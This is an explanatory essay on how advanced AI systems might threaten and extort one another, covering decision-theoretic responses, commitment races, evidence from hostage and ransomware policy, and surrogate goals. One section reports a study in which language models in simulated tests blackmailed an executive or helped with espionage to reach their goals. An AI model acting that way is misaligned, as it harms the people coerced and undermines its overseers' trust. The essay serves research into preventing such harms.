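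The symmetry applies to harm that an intervention prevents, and a refusal policy may not prevent any. In the model, when few targets refuse, more threats are carried out if one more target switches from giving in to refusing without threateners knowing. Removing a threatener at random reduces executions at every level of refusal above zero, unless another threatener takes its place. Baumann sets such second-order effects aside, but displacement could weaken both kinds of measure. Raising a threatener's costs also helps at low levels of refusal, because a smaller share of targets then has to refuse before threats stop being worthwhile.

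Measures aimed at threateners become more important as more targets refuse to yield. If 90 per cent of targets refuse and 10 per cent of threateners make threats regardless, executed threats occur in 18 per cent of encounters, and half of them come from those threateners. If every target refuses, all executed threats come from this group, and only influencing its members can reduce the number further.

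Baumann gives practical reasons both for focusing on preventing threats and for focusing on how to respond to them. It may be easier to stop a powerful AI system from making threats, for example by building in tripwires to detect them, than to work out the right response to every threat. More capable AI systems might also work out the responses later, provided that the main actors of the future dislike extortion and spend some of their resources on preventing it. But most of the harm might come from a few bad actors whom well-meaning people can hardly influence. A misaligned AI system may be more likely to extort others than an aligned one, and its developers would by definition have less control over it. In that case, Baumann thinks it is more important to improve how aligned systems respond, by giving them the right decision theory or surrogate goals.

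## Can a better decision theory make threats pointless?

Baumann suggests that the right decision theory would help AI systems respond to threats, but philosophers have long disagreed about which theory of rational choice is right. A threatener often tries to predict its target before acting, and decision theories disagree about how the target should take that prediction into account. Some writers argue that a rational agent would refuse to give in, and that threateners would foresee this and leave it alone. The argument is convincing for threateners who predict well and respond to what they predict. It offers much less protection against a threatener that commits to its threat without first predicting how the target will respond.

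### Four answers to one threat

Suppose Alice studies Bob before deciding whether to threaten him. If she predicts he would pay $1,000, she sets her button to go off automatically unless the money arrives. If she predicts he would refuse, she leaves him alone, because she doesn't want to lose $500 for nothing. Her predictions are rarely wrong. Bob learns that she has set the button. Should he pay?

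A follower of causal decision theory chooses the act that will cause the best results. Alice made her prediction earlier, and nothing Bob does now can change it. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000, so he pays.

A follower of evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news to learn about. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows how this can matter with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who reason identically but sit in separate rooms. An evidential theorist cooperates because her own cooperation is good news about her twin's, while a causal theorist betrays her twin because she can't influence what the twin does. But Bob already knows that Alice has set the button, so refusing can't bring him good news about that, and he pays even if he follows evidential decision theory.

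Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory instead. Its followers treat a choice as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Alice predicted Bob by working out what his procedure would produce. If it produced a refusal, she would almost certainly have foreseen this and never set the button. So Bob refuses, even though the button is set.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the same answer. Before taking any observation into account, its followers choose a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, and then stick to it. A policy of paying costs Bob $1,000 almost every time he meets someone like Alice, while a policy of refusing usually costs him nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their own theory that also selects policies, so the two theories agree about cases like this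 one.

All four theories imply that Bob would have done well to commit to refusing before Alice studied him. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential theorists would even pay for the chance to do so. The theories differ on what a target should do if it has made no such commitment by the time the threat arrives.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an AI system that follows causal decision theory could not fully fix this by rewriting its own code. In its example, a researcher has a copy of the system's original code and is considering releasing a virus that would cost both of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the code shows that the system would pay. The researcher knows that the system still has time to rewrite itself.

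The causal system reasons that rewriting itself can't influence what the researcher concludes from the old copy. If the researcher has concluded that the system will pay, the virus will be released anyway, and a system that had bound itself to refuse would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So it leaves its code alone, and the researcher, who can follow this reasoning, releases the virus. The system might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

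### How good the prediction has to be

Refusal is not an absolute rule in functional decision theory. In the blackmail example that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the target can pay $1,000 or lose $1 million. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. Above 0.1 per cent, it costs more than $1,000 and the functional theorist pays. (Their own example of an error rate at which she pays, 0.011 per cent, looks like a misprint for 0.11.)

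Bob can tolerate much more error, because his possible loss is only ten times the demand. If Alice threatens everyone who would pay, he should refuse as long as she threatens fewer than one refuser in ten.

The tolerable error shrinks as the threat grows, which is a serious limitation when the threat is astronomical suffering. Suppose the compassionate system in the thousand-star example considers 10^16 minds in agony a million times as bad as losing 100 stars. It would refuse only if the paperclip maximiser, and others like it, threatened fewer than one refuser in a million. A threatener that can easily enlarge its threats and sometimes makes mistakes could therefore get even a functional theorist to yield.

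If functional theorists were known to yield to threateners who predict badly, threateners would have a reason to predict badly. A target that took this into account would count the extra threats as a reason to refuse. Whether it should refuse depends on how many threateners would respond to its policy, the same unknown that the earlier calculation about refusal depended on.

The theory also has unsolved problems. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that refusing a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived is odd, and that someone might take this as evidence that the theory will fail in a case nobody has thought of. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reports no fully satisfactory way to define what would have happened if a fixed procedure had produced a different output, which is what Bob has to imagine.

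### Threateners can choose policies too

These decision theories can strengthen the resolve of threateners as well as targets. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a pure causal decision theorist may be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, in which case targets could ignore it. But if Alice chooses her whole policy in advance and sticks to it, she can press the button after Bob refuses for the same reason that Bob can refuse when the button is set.

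The same difficulty appears in attempts to design fair bargaining rules. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor on the forum LessWrong, examines a rule called the CoCo value. When two parties bargain, each names what it would do if talks failed, and they then split the gain from agreement equally. Each party does best by naming whatever would leave it furthest ahead of the other.

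For Alice that means pressing the button, which leaves her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. Agreeing saves them $10,500 in total, which they split equally, so Bob keeps $5,250 and pays Alice $4,750. Without the button he would owe her nothing. A button that hurt Bob more would earn her more, and Diffractor objects that the rule rewards everyone for inventing worse ways to hurt each other.

Diffractor tentatively suggests counting only the fallbacks that each party would choose if talks failed, given what the other would do. Alice wouldn't spend $500 to ruin Bob for no return, so the fallback is that both keep their $10,000 and Bob pays nothing. Diffractor calls the problem open, partly because many games have several such fallbacks and the rule is hard to extend to more than two parties.

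A deeper objection, raised by one reader, is that an agent that selects its whole policy may really choose to press the button if talks fail, because being that kind of agent gets it a better deal. Alice's threat is empty only if she reconsiders at the last moment. She could also change what she wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI system might publicly rewrite its goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail, which would probably deter blackmailers. It might also rewrite them to make its own threats credible.

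### When both sides can read each other's code

Baumann finds no obvious solution to threats, even between agents that can simulate each other perfectly. Perhaps the threatener foresees that the target would refuse, and so makes no threat. But it seems just as plausible that the target foresees that the threatener will visibly commit itself, and gives in. Baumann doesn't know whether better prediction on both sides would help threateners or targets.

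If only one side predicts well, the other may do better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against an updateless system that can simulate her completely. She doesn't understand the system in detail, but she knows that it will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The system foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

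The human wins because the system adjusts to her and she can't adjust to it. This is why a threatener might gain by never reading its target's code, a tactic that a reader of *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggested. A target can use a similar tactic by refusing without checking whether the threatener has committed to its threat.

Two perfect predictors would never end up with an executed threat, so for someone who wants to prevent astronomical suffering, which side wins may matter less than whether both sides know who has won. The danger arises when both sides have chosen not to predict what the other will do.

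### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why agents might choose not to look at what others have committed to. He considers agents that judge each option only by its expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms.

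An agent loses the advantage of committing first once it learns of the other's commitment, or works out by reasoning what that commitment must be, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before thinking much about the other, although thinking longer would lead to a wiser commitment.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early on to punishing bullies severely, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains, would give. The other uses a rival formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each makes a demand that it considers fair and the other considers bullying, and their commitments force them into all-out war. Agents can therefore make incompatible commitments even when both are only trying to protect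 themselves.

He answered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. An AI system could commit itself by altering its code, and others might find its commitments easier to believe than a person's. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are. His claims were tentative, and he wasn't sure the problem was large. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to it.

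Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one announces that she won't accept less than $6. If Yudkowsky were the other person, he would consider $5 fair and apply the policy of occasional refusal, accepting her demand with a probability slightly below five in six. Her demand would earn her slightly less than $5 on average, so she would gain nothing by making it, however early she committed.

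The reply removes the incentive to commit to unfair demands, but it doesn't make clashes harmless. If she has committed herself anyway, the chance that both get nothing is more than one in six. If she had demanded $9, it would be more than four in nine. The two sides may also disagree about what is fair, as Kokotajlo's AI systems do, and each may then punish the other for what it sees as greed.

Dai was less confident that a solution exists. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve. Kokotajlo expected truly rational agents to handle such races, but not necessarily the first powerful AI systems, whose designers might build in causal decision theory or ordinary game theory. He has since become more optimistic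 and now expects advanced AI systems to cooperate at least as well as people do, partly because training or history gives most agents some defences against exploitation. He still treats the problem as one of his main priorities.

### Does updatelessness solve the problem?

An updateless agent commits to whatever policy looks best before it learns anything, so how good that policy is depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that initially expects most others to back down will choose an aggressive policy. If it meets another agent that started with the same expectation, neither backs down.

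Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they can learn everything and respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Critics answer that the difficulty is deciding which information should affect behaviour. An agent that lets its actions depend on what its opponent does can avoid a collision, but its opponent can exploit that. Ignoring what the opponent does prevents this exploitation but risks a collision. Agents with different starting beliefs will make this decision differently, and nobody has found a rule that suits them all.

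Greater intelligence may help less than one would expect. A very capable system can easily do a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but beating a copy of itself remains hard however capable it becomes. Bargaining with an equally capable rival is partly like playing against a copy, because as each side gets better at finding ways to cooperate, it also gets better at finding ways to secure a larger share. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the related point that the first advanced systems might bargain badly, because intelligence in other areas doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining.

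Some proposals try to slow the race to commit. One would make commitments binding only after a compulsory delay, at the end of which each party could withdraw its own after seeing what the others had decided. Parties could still race within this scheme, and they would all have to adopt it before they clashed.

### Not knowing which side one will be on

Baumann describes an argument that could keep agents from making threats in the first place. An agent that expects others to reason as it does may believe that choosing to extort makes others more likely to extort it. If it is also updateless, it can judge extortion as if it didn't know whether it would be the threatener or the target. It may then renounce threats permanently, even if it later finds that it could profit from one.

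Suppose Alice doesn't know whether she will own the button or face someone who does, and thinks the two are equally likely. One target in five refuses, and the owner then always carries out the threat. As an owner she would gain $700 on average, and as a target she would lose $2,800. If such threats are normal, she therefore loses an average of $1,050 per encounter, so she does better if everyone renounces them.

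She breaks even by renouncing threats if a quarter of the owners she might face would renounce them when she does, and she gains if more would. But if her chance of being an owner were above 80 per cent, she would favour threats even if everybody would renounce them when she did.

A powerful AI system with goals that are hard to attack may be in that position. The argument works best between similar agents of similar strength, while the threat scenario assumes that one agent cares about suffering and the other doesn't. Still, it is one of the few arguments from decision theory that would reduce the number of threateners rather than change how targets respond.

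### Threats between agents that never meet

Some writers also consider agents that can never affect each other, perhaps because they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Each might still work out by reasoning what the other would do. A distant agent could then adopt a policy of causing suffering in its own region unless the compassionate system made paperclips in the compassionate system's region. The compassionate system would have to infer this policy without any message.

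Kokotajlo considers bargaining of this kind a particularly important setting for commitment races, because agents that follow each other's reasoning can't bluff. He credits Dai, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with describing the problem before him. But he is unsure whether bargaining without contact is real. The threatener would need an accurate model of a target it has never observed, and it would gain nothing by threatening a target that never worked out the demand, because that target couldn't comply.

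That suggests a simple defence, to avoid simulating other agents until one has committed oneself, although committing before thinking about the other side is also how a commitment race begins. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, relied on this idea, but within days its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

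### How much depends on the theory

Advanced agents may not all follow the same decision theory, and some may follow none consistently. The table shows what to expect if most of them follow a given theory.

| Theory | Target facing a credible threat | Threatener | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays, unless already bound to refuse or worried about encouraging others | Needs some device to bind itself | Many successful threats, with executions when a bound threatener meets a bound or mistaken target |
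| Evidential | Usually pays, but may refuse if refusing is good evidence that it will face fewer threats later | May hold back if threatening is evidence that others will threaten it | Similar, with fewer threats between agents that reason alike |
| Functional or updateless | Refuses if threateners predict accurately enough | Can stick to a threat without a device, or renounce threats entirely | Fewer threats, with executions where policies clash |

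Causal decision theory makes extortion more profitable, which leaves threateners with more resources to use as they like. Functional and updateless theories protect targets better against threateners who predict a target's response before making a threat. Threats may be most likely to be carried out between two updateless agents that fixed their policies early, without knowing about each other, because neither will reconsider. By contrast, an updateless threatener facing causal targets would mostly get what it demanded, and a causal threatener that foresaw an updateless target's refusal would usually leave it alone.

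Under all four theories, a target gains by becoming known for refusing threats before an accurate predictor studies it. None of them gives a target a good response to a threatener that has already committed to its threat without studying the target. The target can give in, or refuse and suffer the consequences. Its decision theory affects which it does, but only the threatener could have kept it from facing that choice.

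## What do kidnappings, ransomware and tests of AI models show?

The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, and many companies now refuse to pay hackers. Their experience is the closest thing to a real test of refusal. Refusing can lead to fewer threats but make threateners more likely to carry them out, so researchers have to measure both effects. There is some evidence of both in kidnappings.

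### The American policy on hostages

Brian Jenkins, who first studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation in 1972, reviews the U.S. policy of refusing concessions to kidnappers in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). In March 1973 the group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Asked about the demands at a press conference, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours. Nixon's answer became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

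The policy binds only the US government. Families and employers can still pay, and other governments have freed prisoners in exchange for American hostages. The Reagan administration secretly broke the policy. Kidnappers of Americans have therefore sometimes been refused and sometimes been paid.

Jenkins says the policy might not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. He thinks the last reason matters most. Whether or not Washington pays, a group that holds an American gets publicity, a shield against bombing and influence over the local government. In the refusal model, such groups belong to the share of threateners who threaten regardless.

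South American governments responded to kidnappings in different ways at about the same time. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, and later 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to free anyone, and its guerrillas killed an American adviser and went on kidnapping. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas there targeted companies instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's experience suggests that concessions invite larger demands, while Argentina's suggests that when one target refuses, the threats can shift to another.

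By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this to the destruction of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means. He reaches the same conclusion about Europe, where governments more often kept to the law.

### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the strongest statistical case for refusal. It compares three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. It measures how kidnappers' past successes in negotiation affected later kidnappings, using a statistical model that treats the number of kidnappings as a random count around an average rate and estimates from the data when that rate changed.

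They estimate that these successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013. An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), examined violent endings, deaths and concessions, and found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

The groups' behaviour differs less than their reputations do. The table shows how often kidnappers won a concession, using figures Jenkins reports from the 2016 study.

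| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even the countries with a reputation for paying made concessions in fewer than a quarter of recorded cases. Governments often deny paying, so the real difference may be larger. Eight of the ten are also in the European Union, so the second and third groups are not independent tests.

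Jenkins doubts that kidnappers choose victims as carefully as this research assumes. They may not learn a victim's nationality until after the kidnapping. After 2001, al-Qaeda groups also operated in former French territories in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

His own figures show no obvious deterrence. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, had the most kidnappings of the four. Kidnappings of Americans numbered 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 48 in the 2000s. Any effect of the policy is hard to see, because there were only about eight kidnappings a year on average and the number rose long after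 1973.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington think tank New America, uses a different database, which also includes hostages taken by pirates and other militants. The database lists 225 Americans taken hostage since 2001, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

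These counts don't refute the statistical study, because they can't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if Washington had paid. Kidnappers may target Americans because so many are abroad, or because of US foreign policy. Sandler acknowledged in a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), that Americans would be the top target whatever their government did, but he argued that concessions would have made the number kidnapped much higher.

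Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. Concessions can encourage kidnapping even if one government's refusal does little to deter it, because kidnappers can still demand money from others. If they seize whichever foreigner is nearest, they respond to the average chance of payment across all foreigners, so American refusal protects all foreigners a little instead of protecting Americans in particular.

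### What happened to the hostages

In March 2013 kidnappers in Syria seized two aid workers who were travelling together, David Haines and Federico Motka, and held them in the same prison. Motka, an Italian, went free in May 2014. Four months later the Islamic State beheaded Haines, who was British.

*Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a report for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, tested whether this was typical. It drew on 1,485 records of Western hostages and found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American captives and 12 per cent of other Westerners. The groups released 81 per cent of Italian and 69 per cent of French hostages, but only 24 per cent of Britons and 16 per cent of Americans. Nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages, but not whom kidnappers took.

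New America's figures for all types of kidnapper show a similar pattern. Captors murdered 90 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. They murdered about 18 per cent of the Americans and 10 per cent of the Britons in the database, compared with 4 per cent of the other hostages.

A rough calculation combines these death rates with the estimated effect of concessions. Suppose kidnappers would have taken 87 per cent more Americans if the United States had made concessions, the top of Brandt and colleagues' range. They would have taken about 421 Americans hostage instead of 225. If captors had murdered 4 per cent of them, the rate for most other nationalities, about 18 would have died instead of 41. Refusing concessions would then have prevented about 196 kidnappings but led to about 23 more murders.

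The result depends on why captors killed so many Americans. Jenkins thinks jihadists' hatred of the United States was a major reason, and payment wouldn't have removed it. If captors had still murdered 10 per cent of American hostages under a policy of paying ransoms, about 42 would have died, roughly the same number as under refusal. At any higher rate, refusal would have saved lives. The calculation also leaves out people the kidnappers might have killed with weapons bought with ransom money.

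Captors also murder some hostages for reasons other than carrying out a threat. Loertscher and Milton note that some jihadists seem to have held hostages purely for propaganda. They also found that 73 per cent of the executions took place within 30 days of capture, which left little time to negotiate. Jenkins adds that some groups make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can blame the government for the death.

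But the Islamic State did respond to payment. It released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four Americans died there. Jenkins suggests that it may have killed some captives to increase its leverage over other countries whose citizens it held, as one would expect of a threatener whose other targets are watching.

France allows a weak comparison within one country. In 2010 its government resolved to pay less in ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after a failed rescue that year. But some of the hostages died during raids or in reprisal for them, and France never stopped paying entirely.

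Some governments have also tried to stop families from paying. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the crime, that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings but may lead to more deaths and longer captivity. Jenkins is less optimistic that such limits reduce kidnappings, because he saw little apparent change when Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time. He expects such laws to drive negotiations underground and make criminals of people trying to save a relative.

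### Who pays ransomware gangs?

Most figures on ransomware come from security companies, which have customers to attract and often count only their own. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, reports the steepest fall in payment. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) reports that about 28 per cent of victims paid in early 2024 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low for the second quarter of 2026. Where gangs stole data without encrypting any, 15 per cent of victims paid. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* gives 19 per cent for such cases in the third quarter of 2025.

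Sophos, another security company, found no such fall when it surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries. Of the victims whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48 per cent paid, close to the four-year average of about 50 per cent (Sophos, *El estado del ransomware 2026*, Spanish edition, 2026).

Much of the gap may arise because the companies count different victims. Sophos also found that attackers succeeded in encrypting data in 56 per cent of attacks. If only victims whose data was encrypted paid, about 27 per cent of all victims did, which isn't far from Coveware's figure. The two companies still disagree about the trend. A third, Chainalysis, estimates that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid in 2025 and that gangs' income fell for the second year in a row, to about $820 million, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical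 infrastructure orgs* (2026).

The number of attacks is harder to establish, because many victims never report them. In Britain, just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported attacks in a year, and the government believes it is missing significant cases. Without a reliable count, a fall in total payments could mean either that gangs are attacking less, which would show that refusal deters them, or that they are collecting less from each attack, which would not.

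Coveware attributes the fall largely to victims learning that they may get nothing for their money, rather than to any principle against paying. When police took down the gang LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 hackers stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid them to delete the data, but a separate criminal group had samples of it and could continue the extortion. These victims had the same problem as Bob, because Alice can't promise to leave him alone once he has paid. If this explanation is right, more victims would pay gangs that kept their promises.

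Ransomware gangs also lose very little by carrying out a threat, because they only have to withhold the key to a hospital's encrypted files, for example, or publish stolen data. In the refusal model, a gang that lost 1 per cent of the ransom by carrying out its threat would keep making threats until about 99 per cent of victims refused. Real gangs must also pay for the attack itself, so they would stop at a lower refusal rate, but a payment rate of 15 per cent has not stopped them.

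These companies' payment rates don't measure how often gangs carry out their threats. Among victims of data theft alone, the share refusing to pay rose from 81 to 85 per cent between the two quarters. If the number of attacks stayed the same and gangs published whatever victims refused to pay for, the number of threats carried out rose by about 5 per cent. But some gangs may not publish, and others may publish or sell the data even after payment.

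Gangs may also be choosing their victims differently. The average ransom payment Coveware recorded rose by 176 per cent in one quarter, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware attributes the rise to a few very large payments, many of them to a group called Silent Ransom, which threatened to expose law firms' confidential records. We would expect this pattern if threateners respond to refusal by seeking out victims with more to lose, but a few payments in one quarter are weak evidence for that.

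### Britain's plan to ban payments

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The ban is meant to make these organisations less attractive targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It will be part of a National Security Bill. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that organisations that break the ban could face fines, and that medium and large businesses would have to report attacks within 72 hours. Businesses outside the ban could still pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would enforce the ban.

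A legal ban could make a hospital's refusal to pay more believable than a promise would, because attackers can see that the hospital would risk a fine by paying. A ban may also change behaviour most among public bodies. In Sophos's international survey, 72 per cent of local and state government organisations paid, more than in any other sector. However, one security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that many British public bodies already had policies against paying.

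The ban will deter attackers only if they notice it. At a workshop held by the defence think tank RUSI in early 2025, some of the 38 participants thought that most attackers were opportunists who didn't single out Britain, and that Britain probably had less than a tenth of the world's victims. Suppose it has 5 per cent, 30 per cent of victims everywhere pay, and the ban stops every British payment, including those by private companies. The worldwide share of victims who refuse to pay would rise only from 70 to 71.5 per cent. Gangs would have little reason to stop, and British victims would lose the option of paying.

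If gangs do notice, they may attack private companies instead. Jen Ellis, a member of the expert group Ransomware Task Force, doubted the ban would stop attacks unless it applied much more widely. The government thinks extending the ban to all companies would be disproportionate.

### From criminals to AI systems

Kidnappers and hackers are poor models for the agents in the thousand-star example. They often know little about their victims, while an advanced AI system might study its target closely before making a threat. A policy of refusing should therefore deter such a system better, if it responds to what it learns. But Jenkins found that what happened to kidnappers mattered more than any policy on concessions, and no police force would have power over two AI systems that had divided the stars between them. Ransomware is a closer match in one respect, because attackers lose little by carrying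 out their threats, and so would a system that could run suffering minds with few resources.

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether language models would make threats. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from that study, *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic placed 16 major models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in simulated scenarios. In the blackmail test, the model could use a company executive's affair to try to prevent something that was about to happen.

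Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail, helped with corporate espionage or took more extreme actions when their goals required it. Anthropic argued that because models from different developers behaved similarly, the risk was more fundamental than a quirk of one company's models. That is reasonable, but developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways, so the results from the 16 models are less independent than they look.

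The test measured whether models made threats. There was no real executive to refuse, so it gives no evidence on whether a model would reveal the affair after a refusal, when doing so could no longer help it. It also doesn't measure how often models would threaten people in ordinary work, because Anthropic built scenarios in which harmful behaviour was necessary to achieve the model's goals. The threat was also far simpler than the one in the thousand-star example, because the model already had the secret, did not commit itself in advance and did not bargain with an equal.

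Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved this way. That statement doesn't cover later models or unreported incidents. The company also imagined models that act further ahead, against people who might later threaten them. Such behaviour would be closer to strategic extortion than the blackmail scenario, which involved only an immediate danger.

Experiments in which AI agents receive threats are also relevant, because a target's response helps determine whether a threatener follows through. In 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues ran one to test whether a surrogate goal could draw threats away from what matters.

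## Can an agent be built so that executed threats do no real harm?

An executed threat does harm because the threatener attacks something the target cares about. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the threatener can attack instead without doing real harm. The target takes threats against this goal as seriously as threats against what it really values, so the threatener can apply the same pressure. Unlike a refusal policy, which is meant to reduce the number of threats, a surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless when they fail and are carried out.

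### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice, a competitor, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and Bob loses customers.

Now suppose Bob has made his agent, before Alice makes any threat, mind her burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent leave the market. The table shows what happens if leaving would cost Bob $300, which Alice would gain, and the advertisements would cost him $1,000 (both figures are invented).

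| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Bob's loss as his agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in to either threat | +$300 | −$300 | $300 |
| Agent refuses, Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent refuses, Alice burns the money | −$100 | $0 | $1,000 |

The surrogate goal doesn't protect Bob from extortion itself, because he can still lose the market. In the illustrative model of private information, when k is 0.2, moving every threat to a surrogate goal would cut the targets' average loss from 0.32 to 0.24, and the remaining loss would be entirely payments. The threatener would gain as much as before and carry out just as many threats.

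The compassionate system in the thousand-star example has much more to gain. It could come to object as strongly to anyone surrounding ten stars with computers that run meaningless calculations as it does to 10^16 minds in agony. The paperclip maximiser would lose ten stars whichever threat it carried out, so it could threaten to run the meaningless calculations instead. If the compassionate system mistook that threat for a bluff, no mind would suffer when it was carried out. A spiteful threatener would not switch to the harmless threat, because it wants the suffering itself.

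### What has to hold for threats to move

Alice must lose nothing by switching to the harmless threat. If burning money cost her more than the advertisements, or worked less well on Bob's agent, she would go back to the advertisements. If the two threats are equally good for her, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and makes the original threat, the agent will be less likely to give in than it would have been without this change.

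Baumann also considers how threateners would react to Bob adopting a surrogate goal. If it made Bob harder to extort, Alice might punish him for it by attacking his real interests. If it made him easier to extort, threateners would gain more resources. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to leave threats exactly as attractive as before. This is hard, because the effort and resources needed to carry out each threat change with circumstances.

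This neutrality is the main difference from refusing to yield, which deprives threateners of money. A surrogate goal also doesn't require Bob to judge how strong his position is. If he offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much she expected to gain by threatening him. Bob can combine a surrogate goal with refusing to yield, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing would be aimed at the surrogate and do no real harm.

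The surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. Baumann's example is a person who fears death threats and comes to care strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres don't usually occur, so she can live as before. He would make the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that someone who wanted to make a stronger threat would threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. The goal could also stay dormant until someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from trade, as it would under a refusal policy.

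Threateners must also believe that the target has the surrogate goal. If Alice doesn't, she threatens Bob's real interests, and he is no worse off than if he had done nothing. But an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it, or to build the goal into an AI system from the start.

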